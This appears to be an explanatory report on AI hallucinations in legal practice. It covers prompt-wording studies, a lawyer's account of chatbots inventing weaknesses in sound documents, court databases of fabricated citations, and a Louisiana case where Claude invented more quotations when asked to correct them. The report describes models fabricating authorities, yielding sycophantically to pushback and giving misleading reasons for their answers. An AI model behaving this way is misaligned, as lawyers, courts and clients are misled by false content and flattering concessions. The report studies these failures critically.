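Kuk and Harasta did not count how many users permitted the model to say that it did not know. That instruction would be only one of many possible requirements, so the 28.57% figure does not measure how common it was. They also had GPT-4o sort the questions and did not check its work. They warn that another method might give considerably different numbers.

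They argue that open-ended questions make a model more likely to hallucinate and give irrelevant answers. This is plausible, but they did not assess the accuracy of any answer, so the study is evidence only about how people ask questions. It is also from ChatGPT's first year, and people may have changed their habits since.

Advice about better wording will affect few answers if most people still write short, open questions. The organization that runs a tool can instead put a permission instruction in the system prompt. Frank Bold's system prompt already set the structure of the answers, which Kuk and Harasta suggest is one reason question length had almost no relation to answer length (a correlation of 0.059).

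### Criticism of sound documents

Yule Guttenbeil, who runs the Australian law firm Attune Legal, gives AI tools his strongest documents and asks them to tear the arguments apart. In *Hallucinated scepticism* (2026), he reports that the tools almost always invent weaknesses. Some are points that the document already answers, and others are points that the tool had called strengths earlier in the same reply.

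His account describes the error this report covers more directly than any of the experiments do, but it is weaker evidence because he gives no counts, prompts or documents. He is also judging criticism of his own writing, and he could be wrong about whether he has answered an objection.

Guttenbeil advises telling the model that finding no genuine weakness is both acceptable and preferred, though he says this is "still not perfect". The word "preferred" signals which result the user wants, so the model might leave out real weaknesses along with invented ones.

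He also recommends making the model quote each passage it criticizes and say what a stronger version would look like. He thinks the model usually can't do this for an invented weakness. The privacy-policy experiment by Aryal and colleagues casts doubt on this, since their models mostly quoted real sentences and then invented conflicts between them. Still, with a quotation, the reader knows which passage to check. He suggests asking for a neutral summary first, and for criticism only once the summary proves accurate.

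His main method is to keep rejecting the invented weaknesses. After three to five rounds, the model abandons them and, he says, starts to engage with the text. He infers that the early replies reflect how companies set up their chatbots, not the limits of the models.

Sycophancy could produce the same pattern, because the model may withdraw any criticism that the user keeps rejecting, whether or not it is sound. Suppose a model makes 20 criticisms, of which 5 are genuine, and withdraws 80% of each kind under pressure. Three invented criticisms and one genuine one remain. Precision stays at 25%, and although the model has cooperated and the list is shorter, the author no longer sees four of the genuine criticisms on it.

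In Guttenbeil's report, the model wrote that it had imitated a critique. This admission is weak evidence because the model was replying to a user who had just accused it of doing so. In the experiment by Ling and colleagues, models also gave misleading reasons for their answers.

Pushing back on a model's criticism is more reasonable when the user supplies evidence, such as the paragraph that answers it, because the model then has a good reason to withdraw it. A lawyer could test this method by planting a real defect in a document and rejecting every criticism with equal firmness. If the model gives up the planted defect as readily as its other criticisms, the lawyer can't use its withdrawals to tell which criticisms were sound.

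### Court decisions about false authorities

False citations can end up in a public court decision, while invented criticism of a contract usually stays in a lawyer's office or a negotiation. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the database had 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. In November, Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, put the worldwide total at more than 2,000.

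The total had been about 1,600 in June, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). This growth doesn't mean that the errors are becoming more frequent, because the total also rises when Charlotin adds older decisions. Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) reports research showing that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

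Many of the errors involve real authorities. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives a breakdown by LawDistrict, a legal documents company, of 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were citations to cases that don't exist, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. In one British immigration case in Charlotin's database, the tribunal identified one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones.

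The true share of misrepresented cases is probably higher than 26%, because they are harder to detect than fake ones. But lawyers misrepresented cases long before they had language models, so AI may not have caused every error of this kind. Similarly, Lee (2026) notes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a British case's inclusion in his list doesn't establish that anyone used AI.

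The database can't show the effect of prompt wording, because the decisions rarely include the prompt. They often don't identify the tool either. Vaquill counted 587 American entries that involved a lawyer, and for 466 of them (79%) the tool was listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

Courts have little reason to ask for the prompt, because the judge has to decide whether the person who signed the filing checked it, and no prompt wording would excuse not checking. The signer may not have the prompt. In one case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, a lawyer could not produce the research history because a colleague, since suspended from practice, had generated the citations. The lawyer said she had "assumed" that they came from Westlaw.

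Even a complete set of prompts would not show which wordings make failures more likely, because the database contains only failures. If 90% of the prompts had asked for "cases that support my argument", that wording might increase the risk, or it might be how nearly everyone asks. A fair comparison would also need filings in which the same request produced sound citations.

Lawyers occasionally describe the request they gave the model. In *United States v. Czartorski*, a 2025 case in Kentucky, a lawyer said that he had researched relevant cases, entered them into ChatGPT and asked it to "highlight favorable arguments" in them. The court found three fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones. The lawyer had asked the model to support his side and presupposed that the cases contained favorable arguments, which may have encouraged it to invent some. However, only his summary of the request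 is available, and there is no neutral request to compare it with.

### Asking the model to correct itself

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes an order that Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. issued in May 2026 in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a personal injury case in Louisiana. The plaintiff's lawyer had used Claude to write a brief, and a law clerk who reviewed the draft found invented quotations. The lawyer pointed out the errors to Claude, asked it to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

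The order doesn't give the wording of the lawyer's request, but asking for a quotation to be corrected may have contributed to the problem, because it implies that the decision contains a suitable one. If it doesn't, the right response is to remove the quotation and reconsider the argument it supported. Claude may also not have had the text of the decisions, in which case it could not have copied the correct words however the lawyer phrased the request.

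Removing fake cases may not be enough to correct a filing. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, lawyers deleted fake cases but left the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support, and the court held that this was not a correction. In an Indiana case in Charlotin's database, a plaintiff without a lawyer got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained more hallucinations.

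Judge Edwards fined the Louisiana lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The clerk's review had exposed the first set of errors, but the lawyer failed to repeat it after the model changed the text. He has promised that a person with a law degree will check every citation and quotation before he files another brief.

### Published advice and its evidence

Professional rules focus on this kind of checking. According to Vaquill, under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 the amount of verification "will necessarily depend on the [generative AI] tool and the specific task". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an amended state court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

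Judge Edwards's order sets a clearer standard, quoting earlier authority that lawyers must read the decisions they rely on. Reading them would also reveal when a real case doesn't support the argument.

These duties apply however the lawyer worded the prompt, and they would make sense even if a permission instruction had no effect.

Advice on prompt wording needs evidence from tests, but most of it has little. Guttenbeil cites research on why models guess and flatter, but no test of the instructions he recommends. Roberts bases the advice to avoid ambiguity on one flawed script, with no clearer version for comparison. Kuk and Harasta argue for restricting the answer, but they did not compare the accuracy of restricted and open questions.

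Researchers have tested two kinds of wording. The confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed had mixed results on general factual questions. In the legal experiment by El Hamdani and colleagues, permission to say "I don't know" helped some small models and hurt others.

Hicks's organization, Free Law Project, builds free tools that check citations in AI's work against court records. The tools can show that a case is missing from those records or that a quotation is wrong, but court records can't be used to check a model's criticism of a contract.
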